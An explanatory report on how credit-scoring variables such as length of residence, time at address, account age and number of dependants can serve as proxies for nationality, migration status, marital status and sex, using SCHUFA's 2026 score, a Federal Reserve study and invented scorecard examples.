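# Length of residence and number of dependants as proxies for nationality, migration status and sex in credit scoring

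## Credit scores, protected characteristics and proxy variables

A credit score is a number used to rank applicants by their estimated probability of default, or failure to repay as agreed. Lenders usually treat a payment 90 days or more overdue as a default. Banks use scores to decide whom to lend to, how much and at what rate, and in some countries telephone companies and online shops use them too. Much of the information behind a score is financial, such as debts and missed payments. Some of it is about the applicant's life: how long he or she has lived in the country (length of residence), how long at the current home (time at address), and how many people he or she supports financially (dependants). This information does not include nationality, migration status or sex, but it can differ between citizens and foreigners, or between women and men. A lender who scores it may therefore treat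 those groups differently without recording who belongs to which.

### From application form to decision

A scorecard is a scoring model that gives points for each answer or record and adds them up. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for bank examiners, explains how lenders build one. An analyst samples past applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applicants the lender rejected. The analyst then looks for the answers that separate good accounts from bad ones, narrows what may be hundreds of candidate variables to a much smaller group, and sets the points for each answer statistically. The FDIC lists time at the present address, time with the current employer and type of housing as common variables, and gives race as an example of a factor that the law prohibits.

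Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the analyst has to guess from the records of those the lender accepted. As Langenbucher (2022) points out in *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI*, a lender finds out which of its loans went bad but never which refused applicants would have repaid. If earlier lenders rejected most applicants who had recently immigrated, the sample will contain little evidence of how recent immigrants repay.

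Here is an invented scorecard with four variables.

| Variable | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | none / one or two / three or more | 50 / 20 / 0 |
| Time with current employer | over 5 years / 1 to 5 years / under 1 year | 25 / 15 / 5 |
| Length of residence | 10 years or more / 2 to 9 years / under 2 years | 25 / 12 / 0 |
| Number of dependants | none / one or two / three or more | 20 / 14 / 5 |

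Points by themselves only put people in order. To attach a probability to them, the lender compares scores with actual repayment records, a step known as calibration. Suppose that at 100 points nine borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and that each further 20 points double those odds. For a score S, then:

odds of repayment = 9 × 2^((S − 100)/20)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + odds)

The lender also needs a cut-off, the score below which it refuses credit. Setting it is a business decision, because a lower cut-off brings more customers but also more losses. This lender chooses 100 points, so it refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 10%.

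An applicant who has missed no payments, has held the same job for three years, has always lived in the country and has no dependants scores 50 + 15 + 25 + 20 = 110 points. The estimated probability of default is about 7%, and the lender approves the application. A second applicant has the same payment record and time in the job, but arrived 18 months ago and supports three children. This applicant scores 50 + 15 + 0 + 5 = 70 points, which gives an estimated probability of default of about 24%, and the lender refuses. Either difference alone would have led to a refusal, since the short residence would lower the first applicant's score to 85 points and the three children would lower it to 95. If the first applicant had held the job for more than five years, the score would have been 120 points, and three children would have lowered it only to 105, still enough for approval. The effect of a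 variable on a decision therefore depends on how close applicants are to the cut-off, as well as on how many points the variable carries.

The German credit bureau SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the national consumer federation vzbv. SCHUFA launched a new score on 17 March 2026, according to *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*, a notice by the trade association BIIA. The score adds up points on twelve criteria, including time at address, on a scale from 100 to 999, where more points mean lower risk. On SCHUFA's published scale, time at address earns no points for the first seven months and six points after that, then climbs in yearly steps to 63 points in the tenth year, 75 at fifteen years and 94 at twenty. SCHUFA's stated reason is that, statistically, people who have lived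 at an address only briefly run into payment difficulties more often.

For comparison, a record free of payment disruptions earns 264 points, according to the law firm PwC Legal. SCHUFA also gives up to 69 points for the age of the oldest bank contract and up to 81 for the age of the oldest credit card. Somebody who has just moved to Germany, opened a first account there and taken out a first card starts with none of these 244 points. Yet SCHUFA says its criteria do not include origin, sex, age or name, according to the consumer finance site Biallo.

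This also affects people who are not newcomers from abroad. One complaint collected by vzbv came from a 22-year-old who objected to losing points for short contract and address histories, which are normal at that age. Because the federation selected striking cases, they cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that one variable can affect several groups and that a low score on it does not necessarily mean that a person is a migrant.

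### Protected characteristics and the two kinds of discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, that the law forbids or limits as a basis for treating people differently. These traits vary by country and sometimes by type of loan. According to Langenbucher, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects marital status in lending generally, while for home loans the Fair Housing Act protects familial status, which broadly means having children in the household. The number of dependants is therefore much closer to a protected trait on a mortgage application than on a credit card application.

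Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender takes ten points off an applicant's score because she is a woman. The lender cannot defend the deduction on the ground that it makes the score more accurate. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. A scorecard that marks down part-time workers could be an example, since part-time work is often correlated with sex. American lawyers call direct discrimination disparate treatment. Their doctrine of disparate impact is related to indirect discrimination but has its own rules. Later sections cover European and United States law.

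The line between direct and indirect discrimination can shift when a neutral-looking trait belongs almost entirely to one group. Pregnancy is the classic case. Langenbucher recalls that the European Court of Justice regarded it as "inextricably linked" to the female sex, whereas the US Supreme Court had held that excluding pregnancy from a disability benefits plan was not sex discrimination, until Congress changed the law. Length of residence and number of dependants are less closely tied to one group, because citizens returning from years abroad may also have a short period of residence, and men also support children.

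### Nationality, ethnic origin, country of birth and migration status

Writers on credit often refer to "migrants" or "foreigners" without specifying which trait they mean. The law protects these traits differently, and a variable can correlate much more strongly with one than with another. *Links between migration and discrimination* (De Schutter, 2016), a legal analysis for the European Commission, distinguishes between them. Nationality is the legal link between a person and the state that recognises them as a citizen. Ethnic origin is membership of a group with a shared language, history, tradition or descent. Country of birth never changes, and together with the parents' nationality it makes up what human rights treaties call national origin. Migration status is the legal basis on which a non-citizen stays in a country, for instance as a refugee, a seasonal worker or a long-term resident.

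A hypothetical woman was born in Turkey to a Kurdish family, came to Germany at the age of four and later became a German citizen. Her nationality is German, her country of birth is Turkey and her ethnic origin is Kurdish. She has no migration status, because a citizen needs no permit. Her cousin, who arrived last year on a work permit, has the same ethnic origin and country of birth but a different nationality. On the invented scorecard, the woman gets 25 points for length of residence and her cousin gets none.

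The groups also differ in size. According to De Schutter, 19.8 million nationals of non-EU countries lived in the EU in January 2015, while 34.3 million residents had been born outside it, so at least 14.5 million people born outside the EU must have held the nationality of a member state. The mismatch is reversed in Estonia, where about 81,000 people, some 6% of the population, had no determined citizenship in June 2016. They were mostly former Soviet citizens who had settled there permanently, so a scorecard that rewards long residence would give many of them full points.

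The EU directives on racial equality and on equality in employment expressly exclude differences of treatment based on nationality. A nationality rule can still amount to indirect discrimination if it puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage. De Schutter distinguishes between cases where someone deliberately uses nationality in place of ethnic origin and cases where the rule simply affects one ethnic group more severely. Length of residence is connected to ethnic origin less directly, through nationality, and the connections between residence and nationality and between nationality and ethnic origin can each be weak or strong.

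### What makes a variable a proxy

A proxy variable correlates with a protected characteristic and influences the score at least partly because of that correlation. The pairing of association and influence comes from *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), which requires a strong association with the protected class and a causal effect on the model's output. In that paper, a variable x influences a model f if some change in x alters the result while all other inputs y stay fixed, so that f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y). In the invented scorecard, changing length of residence from "10 years or more" to "under 2 years" lowers the score by 25 points whatever the other answers are, so length of residence influences the score.

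A variable that correlates with a protected characteristic does not affect credit scores unless it is used to calculate them. If a bank asks for length of residence only to check identities and gives no points for it, the answers may reveal a good deal about nationality, but every applicant's score would be the same without them.

A variable that affects the score but is not correlated with a protected characteristic is not a proxy for that characteristic either. In a town where citizens and foreigners support the same numbers of people, having three dependants would still lower an applicant's score by 15 points, but it would affect both groups equally, so the number of dependants would not be a proxy for nationality. It might well be a proxy for sex, however. It therefore makes little sense to call a variable a proxy without specifying the characteristic and the population.

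The strength of a proxy can depend on which variable is used to predict the other. Datta and colleagues start from the idea of a perfect proxy, where each of two variables determines the other. Length of residence falls short of this mostly in one direction, because a person who arrived last year is quite likely to be a foreign national, but a foreign national may have arrived last year or forty years ago. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on finding proxies in lending and other regulated fields, treats how best to measure the relationship between a variable and a protected characteristic as an open question. A later section describes the tests in use.

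Not every definition requires both conditions. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) counts any feature that correlates with a protected attribute as a proxy. This definition is easy to check but too broad. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares the competing definitions and warns that there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could pick one that makes almost any variable look like a proxy. Tschantz treats both association and use as matters of degree, which seems right for scorecards, where a variable can be a slight proxy or a serious one.

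The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz take a stricter view. They consider a variable a proxy in the full sense only if it predicts the outcome because the protected characteristic does, perhaps through some third factor that the model lacks. A variable that merely happens to correlate with the characteristic can still produce indirect discrimination, but they would not call it proxy discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) restates their position in causal terms, and the definition above adopts a milder version with the words "at least partly because of that correlation".

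### Deliberate stand-ins, unintended proxies and genuine predictors

A lender may award the same 25 points for long residence with or without intending to discriminate. A lender that wants fewer foreign customers, but knows it cannot openly refuse them, may reward ten years of residence instead, which lawyers call masking. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives the example of an employer who uses a postal code to exclude an ethnic group, and says that accidental discrimination by proxy is probably more common than deliberate discrimination by proxy.

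A variable can become a proxy by accident. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers who are citizens, 5% of whom default, and 1,000 who are foreign nationals, 10% of whom default, perhaps because earlier lenders sold them more expensive loans. Within each group, length of residence makes no difference to the default rate. If 100 of the citizens and 600 of the foreign nationals are recent arrivals, the default rate is 9.3% among recent arrivals and 6.5% among everyone else. An analyst who has no data on nationality will see that length of residence predicts default and include it in the score. But it predicts default only because it is correlated with nationality, and a citizen who has recently returned from abroad will lose points despite being no more likely to default than other citizens.

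Suppose instead that recent arrivals default at 12% and long-settled people at 6%, among citizens and foreign nationals alike. Length of residence is then a genuine predictor, meaning that it predicts default among people who share the same protected characteristic. A lender with only citizens for customers would still want to use it. Foreign nationals nevertheless lose points six times as often as citizens, because recent arrivals are six times as common among them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites Barocas and Selbst's observation that criteria relevant to a decision can also be reliable signs of group membership. In practice, a variable's points may come partly from genuine prediction and partly from its use as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

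Assessing a scorecard that uses length of residence or number of dependants means establishing which of these problems it has and whether deleting the variable would fix it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that policymakers may come to expect lenders to delete strong proxies. However, a lender who chose the variable in bad faith can replace it with another proxy. Even if the lender acted in good faith, the model may recover the same information from the remaining variables, which is why Langenbucher doubts that deleting single variables will achieve much. If the variable is a genuine predictor, deleting it also makes the score less accurate and may raise the price of credit for people whom the score had rightly judged to be safe.

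## How length of residence reveals nationality and migration status

A lender can measure how settled an applicant is by years in the country, time at the current address, the age of the oldest bank account or credit card, the length of the credit history, or the time left on a residence permit. Some of these measures track migration much more closely than others, and they reveal different traits. Years in the country mainly reveal birth abroad, whereas the time left on a permit reveals foreign nationality.

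### Years in the country

A lender who scores length of residence may expect newcomers to default more often because they have had less time to find secure work, have no local repayment record to check, or may move abroad before the loan ends, which would make the debt harder to collect.

For someone born in the country who never left, length of residence equals age. For anyone who came from abroad it is shorter, and the difference gives the age at arrival:

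age at arrival = age − length of residence

A 40-year-old who has lived in the country for five years arrived at 35, and one who has lived there for 36 years arrived at four. A lender who knows their age and length of residence can tell that both came from abroad without asking where they were born.

A lender can identify recent arrivals without knowing their age. Credit applicants are adults, so those who were born in the country and never left have at least 18 years of residence. On the invented scorecard in the previous section, ten years of residence earn full points. Anyone who gets fewer must therefore have moved to the country within the past ten years. Age helps only to identify people who arrived earlier.

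Coming from abroad is not the same as being a foreign national, though. An invented example has 1,000 applicants and a form that counts a returning citizen's residence from the date of return.

| Group | Applicants | Residence under 10 years? | Residence shorter than age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens born in the country who never left | 800 | no | no |
| Citizens born in the country who recently returned | 20 | yes | yes |
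| Citizens born abroad who arrived long ago | 60 | no | yes |
| Foreign nationals who arrived recently | 80 | yes | yes |
| Foreign nationals who arrived long ago | 30 | no | yes |
| Foreign nationals born in the country | 10 | no | no |

A hundred applicants have under ten years of residence, and 80 of them are foreign nationals. If the lender also compares residence with age, it can pick out 190 applicants, including all 170 who were born abroad. Only 110 of the 190, or 58%, are foreign nationals, compared with 80% of the first group. The lender can therefore use age to identify almost exactly who was born abroad, but the result is a less reliable sign of nationality.

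Length of residence can also indicate migration status, because some statuses depend on how long a person has lived in the country. In most EU countries, a non-EU national can obtain long-term resident status after five years of legal residence. A non-EU national who has lived in one of these countries for three years will usually have a temporary permit.

### Time at address

Time at address starts at zero for everyone who arrives from abroad, but also for everyone who moves within the country. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 applicants came from abroad in the past year and 100 others moved within the country. Only one in six of the 120 people with less than a year at their address is then a new arrival. A short time at an address is therefore weak evidence of recent migration, but a long time is strong evidence against it, since someone who has spent fifteen years in one flat has been in the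 country for at least that long.

Lenders tend to treat a long stay at one address as a sign that a borrower has a stable income and will be easy to find. SCHUFA relies only on the statistical link between recent moves and payment difficulties. That link could exist because moving is expensive, because job loss and divorce lead people to move, or because groups with higher default rates move more. SCHUFA's explanation does not distinguish between these possibilities, although only the last would make time at address a proxy for group membership.

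### Account age and length of credit history

The age of the oldest account is the time since the applicant opened the first account known to the credit bureau. SCHUFA uses the wider term "bank contract", which covers any contract with a credit risk, such as a current account with an overdraft, a credit card, a lease or a loan. It reasons that the longer people have kept to such contracts, the longer they have shown that they handle money responsibly, and that banks do not yet know how a new customer will behave. SCHUFA gives a similar reason for credit cards and adds that a card shows the bank's confidence in the customer. Debit and prepaid cards do not count.

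A short account history scores low for a different kind of reason than a short time at an address. A person whose oldest account is three months old has had little opportunity to build a record, good or bad. The low points reflect this lack of evidence, together with the repayment record of other people whose accounts were equally new.

If nobody opens such an account before the age of 18 or before moving to the country, the oldest account can be at most this old:

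maximum account age = age − the larger of 18 and age at arrival

A 40-year-old can have a 22-year-old account whether they were born in the country or arrived at four, so account age does not distinguish people who migrated as children from those born there. A 40-year-old who arrived at 35 can have at most five years of local history, the same as a native aged 23, and a lender who sees only the account cannot tell the two apart. If the lender also knows that the applicant is 40, a five-year history suggests either migration or many years without credit.

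Unlike length of residence, account age also distinguishes foreign arrivals from returning citizens. A citizen who kept an account at home during ten years abroad still has it on returning, while a foreign national who arrives the same day normally has none. Lenders could remove this difference by considering foreign credit histories.

Length of credit history is a broader term, and its meaning varies between scores. In SCHUFA's older scores for individual industries, it includes how long the bureau has known about a person's credit relationships. Other models use the average age of all accounts, which falls whenever somebody opens a new one. For example, a native with accounts that are 20 and 10 years old has an average of 15 years, and opening a third account lowers it to 10. A migrant who arrived five years ago cannot have an average above five years.

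### Remaining validity of a residence permit

A permit's remaining validity is the number of months until it expires. The lender is concerned that the loan may outlast the borrower's right to stay. If a permit has 14 months left and the loan runs for 48, 34 monthly payments fall due after the permit expires, and the lender would find it harder to collect them if the borrower has left the country.

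The expiry date of a residence permit is more closely tied to nationality than any other measure in this section, because citizens do not have permits. In the EU, citizens of other member states do not need them either. A lender that scores the expiry date has to decide how to treat applicants who don't have one. If it gives them full points, every citizen gets full points.

Remaining permit validity is also a doubtful measure of how likely a person is to leave. Many permits are renewable, so the number of months left depends largely on the date of the last renewal. Someone who has lived in a country for eight years on successive two-year permits has 24 months left on the day of a renewal and one month left 23 months later, even if their job, income and plans have not changed. A newcomer with a new four-year permit would look safer on both dates. Borrowers in the United States have sued lenders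 over permit length, and the section on United States law covers those cases.

### Four applicants under SCHUFA's 2026 score

Some of these differences can be quantified using SCHUFA's new score. Three of its twelve criteria measure time directly in the way described above, and the table below gives the points SCHUFA published. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), German law has barred address data from scores since 20 November 2026. The section on removing variables discusses this change.

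| Criterion | Points as the time increases | None held |
|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 0 at first; 6 from seven months; 63 at ten years; 75 at fifteen; 94 at twenty | not applicable |
| Oldest bank contract | 0 at first; 3 from three months; 12 at one year; 23 at four; 49 at ten; 69 at twenty | 18 |
| Oldest credit card | 0 at first; 14 after six months; 23 at one year; 59 at five; 74 at ten; 81 at fifteen | 24 |

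For example, a recent arrival, a long-settled migrant and two natives might all be 40 and have clean payment records. The recent arrival came to Germany eight months ago and immediately rented a flat, opened an account with an overdraft and took out a credit card. The long-settled migrant came at 19, opened an account that year, has had a credit card for 16 years and has lived in the same flat for 12. Both natives have had their accounts and cards for as long as the long-settled migrant. One native moved two months ago, and the other has lived in the same house for 21 years.

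| Applicant | Address | Bank contract | Credit card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent arrival | 6 | 3 | 14 | 23 |
| Long-settled migrant | 63 | 69 | 81 | 213 |
| Native who moves often | 0 | 69 | 81 | 150 |
| Native who stays put | 94 | 69 | 81 | 244 |

The long-settled migrant scores 63 points more than the native who moves often, so these criteria disadvantage people who arrived recently as adults, not people of foreign origin as such. On time at address, the recent arrival scores six points more than the native who has just moved. The native still leads by 127 points overall, entirely because of the bank contract and the credit card. Of the three criteria, account age and card age therefore follow migration most closely, though complaints about proxies often start with the address.

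The disadvantage shrinks slowly. The 40-year-old who arrived at 35 and took out a card at once gets 59 points for the card and at least 23 for the bank contract. Ten years after arriving, a migrant who has never moved within Germany and opened an account and a card immediately has 63 + 49 + 74 = 186 points. The migrant gets the last of the missing 58 points only after twenty years.

A person can lose more points for a short local history than for a recent failure to pay. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that a person who has just resolved a payment disruption gets 100 points instead of the full 264, rising to 152 after two years. Suppose the native who stays put fell behind on a loan and has just paid off the arrears. That person has 244 + 100 = 344 points on the four criteria together, while the recent arrival, who has never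 missed a payment, has 23 + 264 = 287. The remaining eight criteria, which include recent credit enquiries, could reverse the order.

In March 2026 about 25% of the companies that had bought SCHUFA's industry scores were using its new score, and SCHUFA expected about 50% to be using it by the end of the year. The older scores remain available until the end of 2028. Companies can also request further credit data from SCHUFA, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), so the published points may be only part of what a lender sees.

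According to SCHUFA figures reported by Huertas, 83% of consumers stay in the same score class after the change, 9% move up and 8% move down. These figures cover all consumers together, so a small group such as recent arrivals could do much worse, or much better, without visibly changing them.

### Complaints about the new score

The consumer federation vzbv based its June 2026 report on cases that consumer advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. Several people objected to losing points for ordinary decisions, such as moving home or switching to a cheaper bank. One consumer in Hesse asked what a flat had to do with anybody's finances. Another wanted SCHUFA to correct the recorded age of an address and learned that this would require an official registration certificate, which the consumer would have to pay for.

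vzbv concludes that people in the middle of a new beginning can lose points on several criteria at once, even where there is no visible sign of a higher risk. Its report does not mention migrants, but the table above shows why they fit the description: moving to Germany resets the address, the bank contract and the card on the same day, whereas moving from Hamburg to Munich resets only the address.

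These cases show that borrowers who had not changed their behaviour experienced the new criteria as a downgrade, and that some of them could not get an explanation. The cases are not a representative sample, and even a representative set of complaints could not settle whether SCHUFA is right about the risk. The 22-year-old who complained of a low score may well belong to a group that defaults more often, but only repayment data could confirm or refute that.

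### Thin files

A thin file is a credit record with too little history to score reliably. Many newcomers have a thin file or no record at all, and how a bureau treats them depends on its rules. SCHUFA calculates no score for a person it does not know, and tells the company that asked that it has no data. If the person has no bank contract, SCHUFA calculates a score only after it has known them for six months, and adds a warning that it has little information. Once the person has a bank contract, it calculates a score without a warning, however recently it learned of them.

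SCHUFA's justification is that bank contracts are a particularly sound basis for an assessment. This makes sense for a contract with some years of payments behind it, but is less convincing for one that is a week old. SCHUFA itself gives the week-old contract zero points, reasoning that banks know little about new customers, yet the lender receives an ordinary score with no warning. The lender does receive a warning about someone who has had a mobile phone contract for two years but has no bank contract.

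Even more oddly, a newcomer who takes out credit to build a history scores lower on these criteria for a while than one who does not. A second newcomer who arrived on the same day as the recent arrival in the table, but took out only a phone contract, would after eight months have 6 points for the address, 18 for having no bank contract and 24 for having no card. The total of 48 is more than twice the 23 points of the newcomer who opened both. SCHUFA explains that somebody without an overdraft or a card cannot run up debts on them. A first card is still worth only 23 points after a year, one fewer than having no card, and earns more only some time later.

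A lack of credit history can lead lenders to refuse people who would have repaid. The institut für finanzdienstleistungen's *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024) summarises its survey of 50 credit institutions and 50 online retailers on such refusals. The respondents themselves estimated that about 6% of refusals were unjustified. The institute lists missing credit history among the typical causes, and names young people and immigrants as examples. SCHUFA paid for the research. The 6% covers refusals of every kind, so it does not measure how often lenders wrongly refuse migrants.

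A thin file need not lead to a refusal, however. According to the survey, banks rely less on the bureau when the applicant is already their customer, and a recorded default influences the decision more than the score does. A newcomer whose salary has been paid into an account at a bank for a year may therefore get a loan there, while an online retailer that knows nothing else about the newcomer refuses to sell on credit.

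### How recent immigrants in the United States repaid

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) has unusually detailed evidence on whether people with a short local history are less likely to repay. The Board, the governing body of the US central bank, built its own credit score from TransUnion credit bureau records. It used 19 of 312 possible variables, in separate scorecards for thin files, clean files and files with serious negative entries. Scores ran from 0 to 100 according to rank. The Board then compared the scores of 232,467 people with their later repayment.

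Recent immigrants were more likely than other people to have clean files, but among people with clean files, they scored much lower than those born in the United States. The average age of their accounts explained more than two-thirds of this difference. Across all three scorecards, variables about the length of credit history lowered recent immigrants' scores by 12.4 points relative to people born in the country. Their better-than-average payment records offset about half of that. With smaller differences on other variables included, they scored 8.4 points lower overall.

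The Board found that recent immigrants later had fewer payment problems than other people with the same credit score. Its explanation is that their credit records resemble those of much younger people, but they repay like people of their own age. For example, a 40-year-old immigrant and a 23-year-old who each have five years of credit history get the same points for it. The 23-year-old has had only five years of adult life in which to learn to manage money, while the 40-year-old has had 22, most of them in a country whose records the bureau does not hold.

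The score therefore overstated the risk for recent immigrants. Account age did help predict default in the population as a whole, which is why the Board's model used it. The error arises because the model gives account age a single weight, fitted mostly to people who had spent their whole adult lives in the United States, and applies it to people whose earlier history is missing.

When the Board deleted the average age of accounts from the clean-file scorecard, recent immigrants' mean score on that scorecard rose by 6.7 points, and the gap between them and people born in the country fell from 14.6 points to 7.6. Deleting most other variables changed group averages by a point or less, since the remaining variables carried much of the same information. The Board measured accuracy with the KS statistic, the largest distance between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad borrowers,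 which is higher when the score separates them better. Removing the average age of accounts from two scorecards and a related variable from the third lowered the statistic only slightly, from 73.0 to 72.8.

These effects would be easy to miss in a routine check. The Board found that almost none of the 312 variables correlated noticeably with being foreign-born or a recent immigrant, and that the few exceptions all concerned the length of credit history. But a correlation over a whole population is bound to be low when the group is small. If a group makes up a share p of the population, and its average differs from everybody else's by d standard deviations, the correlation is

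r = d × √(p(1 − p))

If immigrants make up 2% of the people scored and their credit histories are on average one standard deviation shorter, the correlation between immigrant status and account age is only 0.14. An analyst who ignores correlations below 0.2 would conclude that account age is unrelated to immigration, even though the typical immigrant loses many points because of it.

The Board also asked whether account age carried weight partly because it stood in for race or age, which the model left out. When it re-estimated the weights in ways that removed average differences between racial groups, for instance by using only non-Hispanic white borrowers, recent immigrants' mean score rose by 0.3 points. When it did the same for age, their score fell by about 0.7 points, because account age received a wider range of points once the model accounted for age. Both changes are small beside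 the 12.4 points that recent immigrants lost through short histories, so most of their disadvantage came from the missing years of credit history themselves.

The study is nearly twenty years old. It covers only people with a US credit record, so it cannot show how immigrants without one would have repaid, and it has no data on years in the country or time at address. Its results apply most directly to SCHUFA's points for the oldest bank contract and credit card, which use the same kind of information. German repayment data could show whether recent arrivals in Germany also repay better than their scores predict. SCHUFA's statistical reasons for its criteria do not show this, because they concern borrowers in general.

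## How the number of dependants reveals sex, family status and origin

Lenders that score the number of dependants may count different people. One may ask how many children live with the applicant, another how many people the applicant must legally support, and a third may take the number from a tax return. Mothers and fathers often give different answers, especially if they have separated, so a high number can indicate a woman on one lender's form and a man on another's.

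### Who counts as a dependant

In *Families and households in the UK* (2026), the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) broadly counts children as dependent if they live with a parent and are either under 16, or 16 to 18 and in full-time education. Under this definition, a father who has moved out has no dependent children in his household, even if he pays for them every month.

Other lenders count people whom the borrower must legally support. A German bank did so for a set of loans from 1973 to 1975 that researchers still use to test scoring models. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) describes the variable as the number of people who depend on the debtor financially and have a right to maintenance. In Germany, these can include adults. Child maintenance has no age limit, according to the European e-Justice Portal, although children who have finished their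 education must usually support themselves. *Maintenance payment in social assistance*, a guide by the German district authority Landkreis Waldeck-Frankenberg, also lists maintenance for spouses, parents and other relatives.

Tax rules count dependants in yet another way. In the United States, the parent a child lives with for most of the year normally claims the child, but that parent can sign the claim over to the other, so the number of dependants on a tax return can depend on an agreement between the parents.

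Even small differences in a form's wording can change what the number of dependants reveals. *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* (2022) uses the popular dataset "Give me some credit", which counts a spouse as a dependant. One dependant could therefore mean a married person without children or a lone parent with one child. On the mortgage company Fannie Mae's standard US form for an additional borrower, applicants enter only dependants "not listed by another Borrower". If a couple with two children apply together and the husband lists both, the wife lists none. An analyst who uses the two entries separately will see a father of two and a woman without children.

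### When the same label points to women or to men

The table shows four invented applicants from two families, each with two children. The lone mother and her former partner have separated. The married father is the only earner in his household.

| Applicant | Children living with the applicant | People who depend on the applicant financially and have a right to maintenance | Dependants claimed for tax |
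|---|---|---|---|
| Lone mother | 2 | 2 | 2, or 0 if she signs the claim over |
| Her former partner, who pays maintenance | 0 | 2 | 0, or 2 if she signs the claim over |
| Married father | 2 | 3 | 2, jointly with his wife |
| His wife, who has no income | 2 | 0 | 2, jointly with her husband |

The invented scorecard in the first section gives 20 points for no dependants, 14 for one or two and 5 for three or more. If the lender counts children at home, the two women average 14 points and the two men 17. If it counts people with a right to maintenance, the women average 17 and the men 9.5. Changing the definition of a dependant moves the disadvantage from women to men, even though the families and the scorecard stay the same.

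*Separated families statistics* (2026) estimates that Great Britain has 2.4 million separated families. Women are 88% of the parents who have sole or main day-to-day care of the children, and men are 86% of the parents who do not. The survey undercounts these non-resident parents, especially those without a maintenance arrangement, who are more likely to be women, so the true share of men may be a little lower. Among parents who pay through the state scheme, the share is higher. *Child Maintenance Service statistics* reports that 93% of the 720,000 paying parents at the end of 2025 were men. A lender who asked only about maintenance payments would therefore have a strong proxy for being male.

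Most parents, however, live with a partner who has the same number of children at home. The ONS figures for 2025 imply about 6.6 million couples with dependent children in the UK, 1.7 million lone mothers and 250,000 lone fathers. If every couple consists of a man and a woman, 55% of parents living with dependent children are women. Among lone parents, the share is 87%. Having children at home is therefore weak evidence of an applicant's sex, unless the lender also knows that the applicant has no partner at home.

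### Living costs and statistical weights

Lenders use the number of dependants in two calculations. In an affordability check, they use it to estimate the household's living costs and see whether enough income remains to repay the loan. In a default model, they give it a weight based on how repayment varied with the number of dependants among past borrowers.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which guarantees home loans for current and former members of the armed forces, publishes the minimum sum a household must have left each month after tax, housing costs and debts. VA Loan Network's *VA Residual Income Chart & Calculator* (2026) gives the minimum for loans of $80,000 or more in the Northeast as $450 for one person, $755 for two, $909 for three and $1,025 for four. A fifth person adds only $37. Under the VA's instructions, which Loan United's *VA Termite* reproduces, lenders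 count every member of the household, including a spouse's children from an earlier marriage who are not the applicant's legal dependants. They may leave out anyone fully supported by another verified source of income.

When the VA proposed raising these amounts by 4% in 1997, it explained that they came from official data on living costs and household spending. They were not derived from records of who defaulted.

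The points in a default model have no such explanation. Borrowers with several children may default more often because children are expensive, because parents lose earnings when a child is ill, because more of them are raising children alone, or because they belong to an age group with heavier debts. An analyst who knows only that borrowers with three children default more often cannot tell which of these reasons the points reflect.

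A lone mother of three applies for a mortgage in the Northeast. She has $3,400 a month after tax. Housing costs, including the new mortgage, will take $1,900 and other debts $350, which leaves $1,150. The minimum for a family of four is $1,025, so she passes with $125 to spare. The minimum for someone living alone is $450, so hers already includes another $575 a month for her children.

The lender then applies the invented scorecard. She gives the same answers as the applicant in the first section who scored 110 points and got the loan, except that she has three dependants. They lower her score to 95, which corresponds to an estimated default probability of about 12%, and the lender refuses the loan.

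The lender may have counted the cost of her children twice, depending on which borrowers it used to build the scorecard. Suppose it used loans made before it had an affordability check. Of 1,000 borrowers with three or more children, 250 had too little income left over, and 24% of them defaulted. The other 750 had enough, and 8% of them defaulted. The default rate for all 1,000 was 12%, compared with 8% for borrowers without children, all of whom had enough income. The scorecard therefore deducts points for having three or more children.

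Once the lender introduces the check, it refuses families like the 250 before it looks at their scores. The families who pass default no more often than people without children, yet they still lose the points. Refitting the scorecard on borrowers who passed the check would remove the deduction in this example. If large families who passed still defaulted more often, a deduction would remain, and the lender would have to look for another cause, such as childcare costs that its table underestimates.

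A lender that counts only children at home and does not ask about maintenance will also assess a father who lives apart from his children as if he had none. In Germany, a father in this position with two children under twelve may owe hundreds of euros a month. The German maintenance table for 2023 set the lowest monthly requirement at €437 for a child under six and €502 for one aged six to eleven, according to the government's FIM Portal.

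### Marital status, age and pregnancy

In *Fair Models in Credit*, Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023) studied 129,457 people who took out small loans from a Spanish lender between 2013 and 2019. The following shares, calculated from their counts, let us compare what a borrower's children reveal about different traits.

| Borrowers | Share with children |
|---|---|
| Women | 51% |
| Men | 36% |
| Single | 21% |
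| Married | 77% |
| Divorced | 72% |
| Under 25 | 9% |
| 25 or older | 47% |

Women made up 41% of all borrowers and 50% of those with children, so borrowers with children were only modestly more likely to be women than borrowers overall. The link with marital status was much stronger, as married and divorced people made up 37% of all borrowers but 66% of those with children. At this lender, the number of children would have worked mainly as a proxy for being or having been married.

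*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) found that marital status influenced its models' predictions more than age, education or any single financial variable did, even though the models met all the study's formal fairness conditions. If a lender drops marital status from a model but keeps the number of dependants, some of that influence may pass to the number of dependants.

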